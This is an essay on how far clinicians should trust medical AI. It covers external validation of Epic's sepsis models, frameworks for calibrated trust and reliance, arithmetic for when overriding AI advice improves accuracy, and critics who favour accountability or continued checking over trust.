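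Most of the new sepsis model's alerts are still false. With the alarm set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. For each case of sepsis in the next twelve hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could catch a very different share. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better. This version was much more accurate than the last, but hundreds of hospitals had again adopted a model before anyone had published an independent test across several health systems.

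Epic's separate model for children has done worse. It caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases among almost 167,000 visits to eight New York emergency departments, and 22% of the cases among Black children, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. Of the children with no alert, 99% did not have sepsis, but that figure is high because sepsis was rare. Only about one visit in 900 involved it, so software that never gave an alert would have been correct for about 99.9% of visits.

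Distrust therefore has to be specific to the product, the version and the patients. A clinician who knows only the 2021 study will distrust the current adult model too much, and one who has read only the 2026 adult results may trust the children's model too much. Distrusting everything Epic makes would also be a mistake. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care, averaged 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites.

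### What clinicians say they fear

Many clinicians are wary of AI that they use every week. Wolters Kluwer, a health-information company, surveyed more than 350 health professionals in 2026. In its *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, 74% of clinicians named loss of skill as one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI, and the same share called fabricated information a major concern. Yet Healthcare Dive reported that nearly three-quarters of doctors and 70% of nurses used AI for work at least weekly. Wolters Kluwer sells its own AI decision support and has an interest in clinicians wanting well-sourced answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

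Fabrication and loss of skill call for different remedies. Better software could reduce fabrication, and clinicians can check individual answers for it. In the survey, 77% said they verify outputs, mostly against trusted databases or by following the citations. Loss of skill is harder to guard against this way, because an accurate system might cause more of it than a poor one if clinicians stop practising what the system does well. Proof that a system is reliable would therefore address the worry about fabrication but not the one about skill. Whether doctors do lose skills is a separate empirical question.

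Clinicians may also overestimate their ability to spot bad answers. Some 73% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was clinically valid without checking an outside source. Peter Bonis, the company's chief medical officer, suggested to Healthcare Dive that more than the other 27% might struggle to do so. For instance, an AI system might cite one real study accurately but leave out others that point to a different treatment. A doctor who felt generally suspicious still wouldn't know which studies were missing.

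### What suspicion costs

Distrust of an unproven tool is easy to defend because the clinician gives up little demonstrated benefit, but she gives up more by distrusting a proven one. In May 2026, the FDA cleared a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports the university's claims that the system detects cases 2 to 48 hours earlier than traditional methods and has cut deaths by nearly 20%. These are the developer's figures, and a careful clinician would want to see the studies behind them. But if they are roughly right, a doctor who doesn't act on an alert until she suspects sepsis herself loses the extra time that makes the system useful.

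Some hospitals remove that delay by having the software summon help directly. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that automatically called the rapid response team, the staff who attend patients when they suddenly get worse. After the change, the team responded more often and fewer inpatients died. The study found only an association, so something else may have contributed to the fall in deaths. Still, it is evidence against requiring a sceptical clinician to approve every alert first.

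Distrust also takes time. Suppose a nurse spends five minutes investigating each alert from Epic's newer model. At 21 to 35 alerts per case, she would spend about two to three hours to find one patient who develops sepsis within twelve hours. That may be worth it for sepsis, which kills many of the people who get it, but she has other patients during those hours. If she is equally suspicious of drug warnings, scan readings and summaries of the record, she will probably check all of them badly. Healthy distrust would have to be selective, which requires her to know where each system tends to fail.

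### Who has to prove what

Defenders of conditional distrust can accept all of this. They would rely on a proven tool, but they think whoever asks clinicians to rely on a system should first produce evidence that they can. The vendor knows how it built the model, chooses which figures to publish and earns money when hospitals adopt it, while the patient gets hurt if the figures mislead. A nurse can't validate the system herself while caring for patients, so until she has that evidence, she should fall back on the care she would have given anyway. The review *Transforming sepsis management* similarly argues that clinicians can't rely on AI tools that nobody has rigorously validated.

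A vendor's own figures are weak evidence that its system has earned reliance. Patel and colleagues found that three of Epic's models, for sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, performed below the ranges Epic had reported when outsiders tested them. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of those tests covered its first-generation models. That is a reasonable point about its current products, but it doesn't help a hospital that relied on the old figures when they were current.

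One objection is that waiting for proof can also kill people. If a tool works, patients go without it while researchers collect the evidence, and ordinary care is a safe fallback only if it is good. The objection is especially strong for sepsis, which clinicians often miss.

A hospital can reduce the downside of waiting by running a new model silently. The software scores real patients, nobody on the ward sees the scores, and the hospital later compares them with what happened to those patients. The hospital has to do this before the ward starts to depend on the alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of Epic's model silently side by side, but their hospitals already needed one of them for patient care. A silent run also can't show whether alerts help, since nobody acts on them.

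For a system to earn reliance, the hospital has to let clinicians respond to its alerts, and it can begin with responses that do little harm when an alert is wrong. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest adding flagged patients to a sepsis watchlist, for which the newer model raises only 4 to 8 alerts per true case over a whole stay. A false alert then takes some extra attention. The fluids that Adam Hart refused to start could have harmed his patient, so a protocol that orders fluids in response to an alert should require much stronger proof.

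Clinicians also need to know about the evidence that a system works. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 27% of doctors and nurses knew of their organisation's policies on AI, and 35% of those knew of any guidelines for checking its accuracy, or about one clinician in eleven overall. The rest may have good reason to distrust a system even if their own hospital has already tested it.

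## The case for calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means trusting a system more when it performs well and less when it performs badly. Most researchers who write about clinicians and AI think clinicians should aim for some version of this. Suppose a hospital tests a sepsis model on its own patients and tells the staff the results. A nurse who had distrusted the model for lack of evidence should then adjust her trust according to how well it did.

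Advocates of calibrated trust dispute the assumption that more trust is always better. According to *MDEF-AI*, that assumption leads researchers to misdiagnose failures. They look for ways to raise trust when patients suffer because clinicians rejected AI advice, but look for faults in the algorithm when clinicians accept the advice and errors follow. Because researchers rarely analyse the two failures together, a hospital that follows their recommendations could reduce one while increasing the other, for example by promoting a tool whose users already accept too much of its advice.

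A clinician with calibrated trust weighs advice critically before accepting or rejecting it, according to *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* also calls for the ability to adjust reliance to the clinical context, the level of risk and signs that the system is uncertain. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described working in roughly this way. They read the chest X-ray themselves, consulted the software as a second opinion and rechecked the findings where the two disagreed.

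Some evidence suggests that calibrated trust helps. Strong and colleagues found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and these reported benefits such as more accurate diagnoses. But three of the 11 also linked reliance on the AI to over-reliance or bias, so good overall calibration doesn't rule out bad decisions in particular cases.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

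Lee and See describe several ways trust can fail to match what a system can do. Calibration is how closely trust matches the system's abilities overall. A nurse who accepted Epic's published figures for its first sepsis model trusted it too much, and one who judges the current version by the first model's performance probably trusts it too little.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an emergency doctor uses three programs that are right 95%, 80% and 65% of the time, and she expects 82%, 80% and 78%. Her expectations are correct on average, but she trusts the three programs almost equally. She will waste effort double-checking the best one and accept too many wrong answers from the worst.

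Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or a particular situation. One program might look for a dozen conditions on a chest film and be excellent at finding a collapsed lung but poor at finding broken ribs. A doctor whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the program for the first task but not the second. If she has only a general opinion of the program, she will be wrong about its ability on at least one of these tasks.

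Trust can also be specific in time. A doctor whose trust has high temporal specificity would give very little weight to a score that Epic's first sepsis model produced before anyone had ordered a blood culture, because the model barely beat chance at that stage. She would also be more cautious after a software update until somebody had tested the new version.

A general tendency to trust does not seem to stop people from noticing when automation fails. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the other participants detected 18.7%. If suspicion made people alert, one would expect the opposite. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to how well the automation works, though they say this needs more research.

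### Good and bad reasons

A clinician's trust can match a system's quality by luck, so the ethicists Starke and Ienca also consider the reasons behind trust. They distinguish eight cases, based on whether a person trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person's reasons are good or bad. Most of their examples involve patients but apply equally well to clinicians.

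| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts a trustworthy system** | It has a good record and sound validation | It is convenient to use |
| **Trusts an untrustworthy system** | Its advice for this patient matches the guidelines | Its maker advertises aggressively |
| **Distrusts a trustworthy system** | It has just given dangerous, outlying advice | The user believes an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the company's chief executive |
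| **Distrusts an untrustworthy system** | Its makers trained it only on data from other populations | The user assumes, without evidence, that the chief executive belongs to a secret cabal |

Starke and Ienca consider only two of the eight cases sound. One is trusting a trustworthy system because of the evidence for it, and the other is distrusting an untrustworthy system because of its actual defects.

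Starke and Ienca's most debatable claim is that trusting a good system for bad reasons is still a fault. Suppose two doctors use the same excellent program, one because she has read the validation studies and the other because it is quick. Their patients do equally well. Starke and Ienca argue that the second doctor would probably trust a bad program too, if it were just as quick. They think we should judge the general rule she follows, not only its result in one case.

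This seems right for clinicians, who will use many systems over a career as vendors replace old ones. Starke and Ienca don't ask every doctor to investigate every product herself, which would be too demanding. They accept regulatory approval as a good reason to trust a product if suitable randomised trials support it. Its popularity with other hospitals would be a much worse reason, as the history of Epic's first sepsis model shows.

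Two of the other combinations are harder to classify because the doctor can judge the output correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the system. A doctor who sees a normally reliable program recommend a dangerous dose should reject the dose, but Starke and Ienca think she would be wrong to disregard the program altogether. If a poor program's advice matches the guidelines, that is a good reason to accept the advice, but not to accept what the program recommends for the next patient. Starke and Ienca mention Watson for Oncology as a system that might suit one patient and be dangerous for others.

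### Confidence in a single output

The opposite mistake is to judge an output only by the system it came from. A doctor who knows exactly how often a program is right has calibrated trust in it overall, but she can catch its errors only if she trusts some outputs more than others.

Health Education England's *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence*, written for England's National Health Service (NHS), uses "confidence" instead of "trust" for a belief that can vary by degrees and from one case to the next. It treats trust as a belief that is usually all or nothing, and trustworthiness as a quality that a product has to earn.

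Under this framework, regulators, researchers and hospitals first establish that a technology is trustworthy, and it is good if clinicians become more confident in it as a result. Clinicians still have to weigh each output against everything else they know about the patient, and sometimes they should have little confidence in an output even though the technology is trustworthy.

The two steps matter more than the new word. Lee and See already treat trust as a matter of degree, so anyone who uses their definition can make the same point and keep the word "trust". Separating the steps makes it clearer that once a hospital has tested a program, a nurse's remaining job is to notice when her patient is unusual.

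Health Education England gives several examples of patients for whom clinicians should trust AI less. In one, a program that looks for lung tumours receives an X-ray of someone who has had a lobe of a lung removed. Its training data included no such X-rays. A well-designed program would detect that the image is unusual and warn the user to rely less on its result. In another, a program rates a man's risk of prostate cancer as high, but he takes an uncommon drug that may change how his prostate looks on a scan. His doctor has good reason to doubt the score and should make her own assessment.

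How far a doctor should trust an output also depends on what information the program used. Suppose a skin-lesion program returns "benign" for a patient with several risk factors for skin cancer. If the program used only the photograph, the doctor should take the risk factors into account herself and may want to refer the patient anyway. If it also used the risk factors, adjusting for them again would count them twice. Some people interviewed by Health Education England suggested treating an AI output like a report from an outside specialist, such as a pathologist, who has only some of the relevant information. This suggestion is practical because clinicians already know how to read such reports, but the comparison is imperfect because a doctor can phone a pathologist to ask what information he had.

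Many systems report their own certainty, which could help a clinician decide which outputs to check. These figures also need to be calibrated, meaning that a program that reports 80% certainty should be right in 80% of such cases. Health Education England warns that programs often fail this test, for instance by reporting 80% certainty and being right only 70% of the time. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* therefore argues that health systems should require evidence of calibration. One common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated program.

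A program can have no calibration error and still give the doctor no help in deciding which answers to check. This happens if it is right 90% of the time and labels every answer "90% certain". Suppose another program is also right 90% of the time, but it is 98% certain of 600 answers and 78% certain of the other 400, and both figures are accurate. It makes 12 errors in the first group and 88 in the second, so a doctor who checks only the 400 less certain answers will review 88 of the 100 errors.

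A low confidence figure is not enough reason to overrule the program, because the doctor may be even less likely to be right. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, argue that she needs to compare the AI's chance of being right on this case with her own. Her confidence is a poor guide to her own chance. In their experiment, 293 people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers estimated each person's accuracy from how that person would probably have decided similar cases. People relied on the AI more appropriately when the system used both estimates than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Guessing incomes is very different from practicing medicine, though, and a hospital would need good records of how each doctor had done on similar patients.

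### When overriding the AI helps

Simple arithmetic shows how selective a clinician has to be. Take a yes/no decision, such as whether a lung has collapsed. The AI is right with probability *a*. The clinician overrides a share *d* of its wrong answers and a share *f* of its right ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. Her accuracy is then:

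accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Suppose a clinician checks the advice of an AI that is right a fraction *a* of the time. She corrects a fraction *d* of its wrong advice and mistakenly overrides a fraction *f* of its correct advice. Her accuracy is *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*, where the first term is the correct advice she accepts and the second is the wrong advice she corrects. If she always deferred, her accuracy would be *a*. Checking is therefore more accurate than always deferring only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *af*, which means that more than half of her overrides have to be right.

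Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and a clinician catches half of its errors. Among 1,000 patients, the AI makes 100 errors and she corrects 50. To do better than the AI alone, she must reject fewer than 50 of its 900 correct answers (*f* below about 5.6%). If she rejects 5% of them, she makes 905 correct decisions, slightly better than the AI's 900. If she rejects 10%, she makes 860.

The better the system, the less room she has for mistakes:

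| AI is right | Its errors per 1,000 patients | Errors she corrects, if she catches half | Share of right answers she must stay below overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 150 | 21.4% |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |

A clinician who is right 80% of the time on her own makes 800 correct decisions in 1,000 cases. If she uses the 90% AI, catches half of its errors and rejects 10% of its correct answers, she makes 860. The AI has helped her, but she would have done better still by always deferring to it, which would give 900. Both are true whenever *f* lies between about 5.6% and 16.7%. In a trial that only compared doctors with and without the AI, all of these results would count as a success.

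If her errors and the AI's are independent, both are right for 720 patients, both are wrong for 20, the AI alone is right for 180, and she alone is right for 80. They disagree about 260 patients, and the AI is right in more than two-thirds of those cases. If she knows only the two answers, she should defer to the AI every time, which gives 900 correct decisions. She could in theory reach 980 by always picking the right side, but to get above 900 she needs information about the particular case, such as the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw.

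An accurate report of the AI's certainty is another source of such information. Suppose the program was 98% certain of some answers and 78% certain of others, and the clinician still catches half of the errors in each group. To correct more errors than she introduces, she would have to override fewer than about 1% of the correct answers in the confident group, but she could override up to about 14% in the doubtful group. A sensible clinician would accept nearly all of the confident answers and spend her time on the rest, rather than never checking or being equally suspicious of every answer.

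This arithmetic leaves out the time that checking takes. It also counts all errors equally, although missing a collapsed lung may be far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. And many medical decisions have more than two options, so a doctor who rightly rejects one drug may choose another wrong one. For such decisions, *d* should include only the errors that the doctor corrects. Experiments are needed to find the values of *d* and *f* that clinicians achieve in practice.

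### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers often measure reliance by how frequently people agree with the AI, or by how frequently they switch to its answer after first giving a different one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found each measure in eight of them. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

Suppose two doctors are each right 80% of the time alone, and the AI they both use is right 90% of the time. Each sees 1,000 patients, at first disagrees with the AI on 260 of them, and then switches to its answer for 180 of those. Doctor A is fairly good at telling when to switch, and Doctor B is not.

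| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (180 cases) | 150 | 110 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (80 cases) | 30 | 70 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 92% | 92% |
| Share of disagreements in which she switches | 69% | 69% |
| Final accuracy | 92% | 84% |

Both doctors have the same agreement and switching rates, but Doctor B makes 80 more wrong decisions and would have done better by always deferring to the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they reject.

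A better method is to look separately at the disagreements in which the AI was right and those in which the person was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two such measures:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches. Doctor A scores 150 out of 180, or 83%, and Doctor B 61%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person stands firm. Doctor A scores 50 out of 80, or 63%, and Doctor B 13%.

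*Adjust for Trust* (2025), whose experiments included a diagnosis task, measures failures instead. Over-reliance is the share of disagreements with a wrong AI in which the user switches to the AI's answer, and under-reliance is the share of disagreements with a correct AI in which the user doesn't. For a yes/no decision, each is 100% minus one of the two measures above. It is important to report both, because a single average could hide that someone who always switches scores 100% on AI reliance and zero on self-reliance.

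These measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell from those cases whether the person relied on the AI. Almost half of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older approach that counts any final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. By that standard, Doctor A over-relied on the AI for the 20 patients they both got wrong, even though the AI didn't change her answer. The newer measures avoid this, but they may miss cases in which a wrong AI agrees with a doctor and so stops her from looking again and finding her own mistake.

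*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with the best result they could get by combining their own prediction with the AI's. If Doctor B has only the two bare answers, that benchmark is 900 correct decisions, not 980. It would be unfair to blame her for missing the other 80, but she did lose 60 decisions she could have got right by deferring to the AI.

Many medical estimates are more or less accurate rather than simply right or wrong. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. An estimate that is three days off is better than one that is ten days off, and any cut-off for "correct" would be arbitrary. So the researchers compared the model's error with the error in the clinician's initial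 estimate, made before she saw the model's. She under-relied on the model if its estimate was closer to the truth than hers and she didn't move towards it, and over-relied on it if its estimate was further from the truth and she did.

For example, suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, the clinician's first estimate is 27 and the model's is 29. Moving to 28 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 27 is under-reliance. The definition gives an odd result if the two errors lie on opposite sides of the truth. If her first estimate is 29, the model's is 32 and she moves to 30, she is exactly right, but she has over-relied because the model's error was larger than hers. Nicolson and colleagues say they are judging whether the model's relative accuracy justified her behaviour, not whether her estimate improved. That makes sense for measuring judgement, but it ignores the way errors can cancel out, one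 of the main benefits of a second opinion.

By this definition, clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of the images when they saw its estimates. That figure is hard to interpret alone. The model was usually more accurate than the clinicians, so one who always moved towards its estimate would score well, and two of the ten agreed with all its predictions. Seeing the estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, but the model's own average error was only 9.4 days. Like the doctor who made 860 correct decisions, they did better with the AI than without it, but worse than if they had copied it. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the fetus and don't judge its age by eye.

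It would be much easier to ask clinicians how much they trust a system, but their answers can't show whether they accept the right outputs. Raees and Papangelis note that people may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, and others may have to use a system they don't trust, as Melissa Beebe felt she did. In the ultrasound study, clinicians' average willingness to use such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the course of the study, even though their estimates had become much more accurate with its help. With only ten participants, the drop could be due to chance, but a hospital that relied on the survey might have dropped a useful tool.

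The behavioural measures have their own problems. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants were laypeople or other novices, so the measures have had little testing on professionals. Most of the studies also asked people to decide before they saw the AI's advice. On a ward, the advice often comes first, and nobody records what the doctor would have thought without it. A hospital could ask doctors to enter their own answers first, but Ma and colleagues note that this tends to make people rely on the AI less, so it would change the behaviour the hospital wanted to measure. The hospital would also need to know the right answer for each patient, which is much harder at the bedside than in an experiment.

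## The case for aiming at something other than trust

A hospital can't easily tell whether its clinicians' trust in medical AI matches its reliability, because for many patients nobody ever learns which advice was right. Some critics conclude that trust is the wrong aim, but they propose different replacements. A group of ethicists and sociologists wants enforceable rules that make companies answer for medical AI, so that nobody has to depend on the companies' goodwill. An eye specialist and an education researcher want clinicians to keep checking outputs, which they think trust discourages. Several computer scientists would judge the software by whether it leads to better decisions, regardless of how clinicians feel about it.

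### Reliable machines and answerable people

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on medical AI but can't trust it, and he defends this claim by comparing two people who depend on somebody else. Stan, a thief, has seen Jane leave home at nine every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do it again so that he can burgle the house. Brendan, who is in pain from a chronic illness, goes to the GP who has looked after him for 15 years. It would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane as Brendan trusts his doctor.

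Some philosophers explain the difference by motives. Brendan believes that his doctor cares about his interests, whereas Jane has no thought of helping Stan. Others say that trusting someone means judging that she ought to do something, so she is to blame if she doesn't try. Hatherley argues that medical AI doesn't qualify for trust on either account. It has no motives, and if it misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician. He prefers the term "reliable AI" to "trustworthy AI", the term the European Union's expert group adopted.

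Hatherley worries mainly about patients' trust in their doctors. If AI remains a tool like a stethoscope, patients will go on trusting the doctor who interprets it. But if it outperforms doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, he thinks doctors will be obliged to defer to it. Patients would then depend largely on a machine that can't care about them or owe them anything. They might also lose some practical benefits, since patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and stick to their treatment.

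It isn't clear that patients' trust would move to the machine in this way. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* describes patients at a hospital that used AI to help diagnose prostate cancer. Their trust in the AI grew out of good past experiences with health professionals, and they expected those professionals to remain accountable. But doctors were still in charge, so these patients' views are weak evidence of what would happen if doctors routinely deferred to AI.

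In *Medical AI*, Mainz (2023) replies that some definitions of trust do apply to machines. Under one, which he takes from the philosopher Coeckelbergh, an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. This is a poor standard for a hospital, because Epic's first sepsis model would have met it for as long as hospitals believed the marketing.

Mainz's better objection is that it hardly matters whether AI can be trustworthy. He compares complaining that it can't be to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. He says people mostly care whether the system is accurate and consistent, though they should also care about bias.

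Mainz also denies that trusting someone creates an obligation. In his example, a Jehovah's Witness will survive surgery only if his daughter gives him blood. He refuses, trusts his doctor not to tell his wife about the option, and dies. If trust created obligations, the doctor would have had a moral duty to keep quiet, which Mainz finds implausible. Many doctors would probably say that the duty existed, but they would trace it to the confidentiality they owe every patient. That would still support Mainz's claim, because this patient's trust would have added nothing to the duty.

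The dispute makes little difference to a clinician deciding whether to act on an alert. Hatherley and Mainz both think she should follow a system that reliably outperforms her, and they cite the same passage in support. Hatherley's argument matters more after something has gone wrong, because if software can't owe anybody anything, injured patients and misled clinicians need some person or company to hold responsible.

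*Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) argues for settling responsibility before anyone asks for trust. The paper is about the public, not clinicians. Governments and technology companies often treat the public's supposed lack of trust as an obstacle to medical AI. The paper argues that trusting a company means accepting that it is free to betray you, and that the technology companies entering healthcare have given the public little reason to accept this.

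Kerasidou and colleagues' main example is care.data, an English scheme from 2013 to reuse primary-care records for research and other purposes. People objected to the commercial use of their records and the loss of privacy, and the scheme failed. Policy-makers tend to remember it as a lesson in how damaging it is to lose public trust. Kerasidou and colleagues say this lesson is incomplete, because the people running the scheme hadn't taken those objections seriously.

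They would base the relationship on reliance instead, meaning dependence on predictable behaviour. Contracts, regulations and penalties make a company's behaviour more predictable by giving it selfish reasons to behave well. Trust might develop later, if the company earns it. Voluntary codes of ethics can't replace these measures, because reports suggest that they barely change what technology workers do, and a company's promise reassures only people who already trust the company. Graham makes a similar proposal for data sharing, which *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* adapts to AI. Developers would have to meet standards of transparency, accountability and representative data, or face sanctions.

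The argument applies to clinicians too. Kerasidou and colleagues cite legal scholars who found that gaps in English law seemed to protect technology companies and leave clinicians answerable for defects in the AI they chose to use. A doctor who trusts such a system takes on a risk that its maker has avoided. If the maker had to pay for some of the harm, it would have a stronger reason to look for errors before doctors encountered them.

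Enforceable rules work only if somebody enforces them, so people who rely on them instead of a company's goodwill depend on the regulator's competence. A company can also meet every requirement for average accuracy and still sell a system that fails an unusual patient. A nurse who knows that the vendor is liable for the system's mistakes still doesn't know whether a particular sepsis alert is correct.

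### Keeping the checks on

In *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (October 2026), Joel Hanhart, a retina specialist, and Anat Zohar, who studies how people monitor their own thinking, argue that courses in calibrated trust defeat their own purpose. Following Ferrario and colleagues, they define trust in a medical algorithm as relying on it while checking it less. The courses are meant to make clinicians check outputs, but by this definition, teaching clinicians to trust outputs, even to the right degree, teaches them to check less.

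Hanhart and Zohar would reserve trust for the developer, the regulator and the hospital, because these can make commitments and answer for breaking them. In their view, a clinician should rely on an output rather than trust it, and only as much as she can validate. She may have excellent reasons to trust everyone behind a system and still not know whether to rely on its result for a particular patient. They think the typical error in using diagnostic AI is to move from trusting the institutions to relying on the result without noticing.

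In a hypothetical case, a trainee is examining a 58-year-old man who has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years. The retinal screening system IDx-DR has given a negative result. The FDA has authorised the system, the hospital has bought it and a journal has published the trial. But the photograph is near the lower limit of acceptable quality, and the trial recruited extra patients who were likely to have the retinal disease the system screens for. At the trial's reported sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7%, about one negative result in 65 would be wrong in a clinic where 10% of patients have that disease, and about one in 18 where 30% have it.

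Doctors have always depended on colleagues whose reasoning they can't fully inspect, so it isn't obvious why algorithms need special treatment. Hanhart and Zohar point to three differences between relying on a colleague and relying on an algorithm.

Doctors can't question an algorithm or hold it to account. A radiologist may be unable to say exactly why a nodule looks malignant, but another doctor can argue with her, and her profession can discipline her. With software, a doctor has to find other ways to test the result. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three departments of a teaching hospital. The radiologists examined the software's results properly in only one department, where they were reading chest CT scans and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier images. In the other two departments, they accepted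 or dismissed the results without much scrutiny. A single X-ray of a hand, for example, gave them almost nothing to work with. Language models are a partial exception, since a doctor can ask one to defend its answer, but she then has to check that defence too, and no one can discipline the model.

An algorithm's errors also fall on whole classes of patients at once. One radiologist misses things because she is tired or has a particular blind spot, and her colleagues tend to miss different things. A model that does badly on some group of patients does badly on them in every hospital that uses it. This makes its errors more dangerous, but it also means one hospital can discover a fault and warn the others.

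The last asymmetry is that an algorithm is validated on a population, while a doctor has to decide what to do for one patient. Hanhart and Zohar say that high average accuracy entails nothing about whether the system has classified this patient correctly. They are right, but the same limit applies to every blood test and drug trial. Doctors routinely apply population figures to individuals and adjust them when a patient differs from the people in the study. The useful question is whether the patient does differ, which the training that Hanhart and Zohar propose addresses directly.

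They want clinicians to learn three competences, each of which an examiner could test:

| Competence | What it involves | How a trainee could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated reliance | Judging how far to rely on this output for this patient | Says which population the system was validated on and whether the patient belongs to it, and names a condition under which she would not rely on the output |
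| Awareness of distributed epistemic labour | Knowing which parts of a conclusion came from people and which from software | Maps the software's contributions to a diagnosis and finds the last point at which somebody exercised independent judgement |
| Vigilance towards confidence-masked uncertainty | Recognising that a system can report high confidence when it is out of its depth | Takes a case in which the software agreed with her and explains what the agreement did and didn't establish |

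The last competence addresses a weakness in how clinicians usually guard against error. A doctor who finds a scan puzzling feels uneasy and slows down. A program that reports 94% confidence removes that unease, even if the image came from a type of scanner absent from its training data. Some software can detect unfamiliar images and warn the user, as Health Education England recommends, but an ordinary confidence score doesn't provide that warning.

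Hanhart and Zohar say these competences can be taught because they consist of knowledge. They cite a decade of evidence that general instruction in cognitive biases and reflection doesn't reliably improve diagnosis. It does help to have doctors work through the features of a case that support or contradict their leading hypothesis, which draws on specific medical knowledge. Similarly, a prescriber needs to know when not to give a drug, but not how a chemist synthesises it. The comparison is sensible, but Hanhart and Zohar offer a conceptual argument with no new data, and nobody has yet shown that teaching the three competences helps clinicians catch wrong outputs.

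### How much of the dispute is about words

Advocates of calibrated trust might reply that they mean the same thing Hanhart and Zohar mean by calibrated reliance. Hanhart and Zohar concede that "the quarrel is one of words" in that case, but they think calling it trust still does harm by recommending an attitude that consists of checking less.

Their argument depends on a definition of trust that many of their opponents don't use. Lee and See define trust as an expectation, and a doctor can expect a system to be right and still check it. The expert panel behind *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed on a minimal definition of trust as giving a system discretionary power over a specific task, and said that people should promote trust only when it has good grounds. Other researchers mix the terms. *MDEF-AI* uses "appropriate reliance" to mean that clinicians' confidence tracks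 a system's real reliability, which is close to what most people call calibrated trust.

We can test whether the two sides really disagree by comparing what each would tell a clinician to do. When a patient has had a lobe of a lung removed and the X-ray is unlike anything in the software's training data, advocates of calibrated trust would tell the radiologist to trust the output less. Hanhart and Zohar would tell her that the system's validation doesn't cover this patient. She reads the film herself either way, so in this case the two sides differ only in wording.

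The two sides disagree about what a doctor should do when nothing looks wrong. Suppose a good system and a competent doctor agree about an ordinary patient. An advocate of calibrated trust would usually let the doctor accept the result and spend her time on doubtful cases. Hanhart and Zohar want her to examine agreement as carefully as disagreement, because she and the system could both be wrong.

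The arithmetic partly supports each side. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. If their errors are independent, then among 1,000 patients the AI is wrong about 80 of the 260 on whom they disagree, but only 20 of the 740 on whom they agree. An hour of rechecking disagreements will therefore find many more of the AI's errors than an hour of rechecking agreements. But if the doctor and the AI tend to misread the same images, they might both be wrong about 60 patients. A doctor who rechecked only the disagreements would then miss 60 of the AI's 100 errors. Rechecking a sample of the agreements seems a better use of time than ignoring them or treating them all as suspect.

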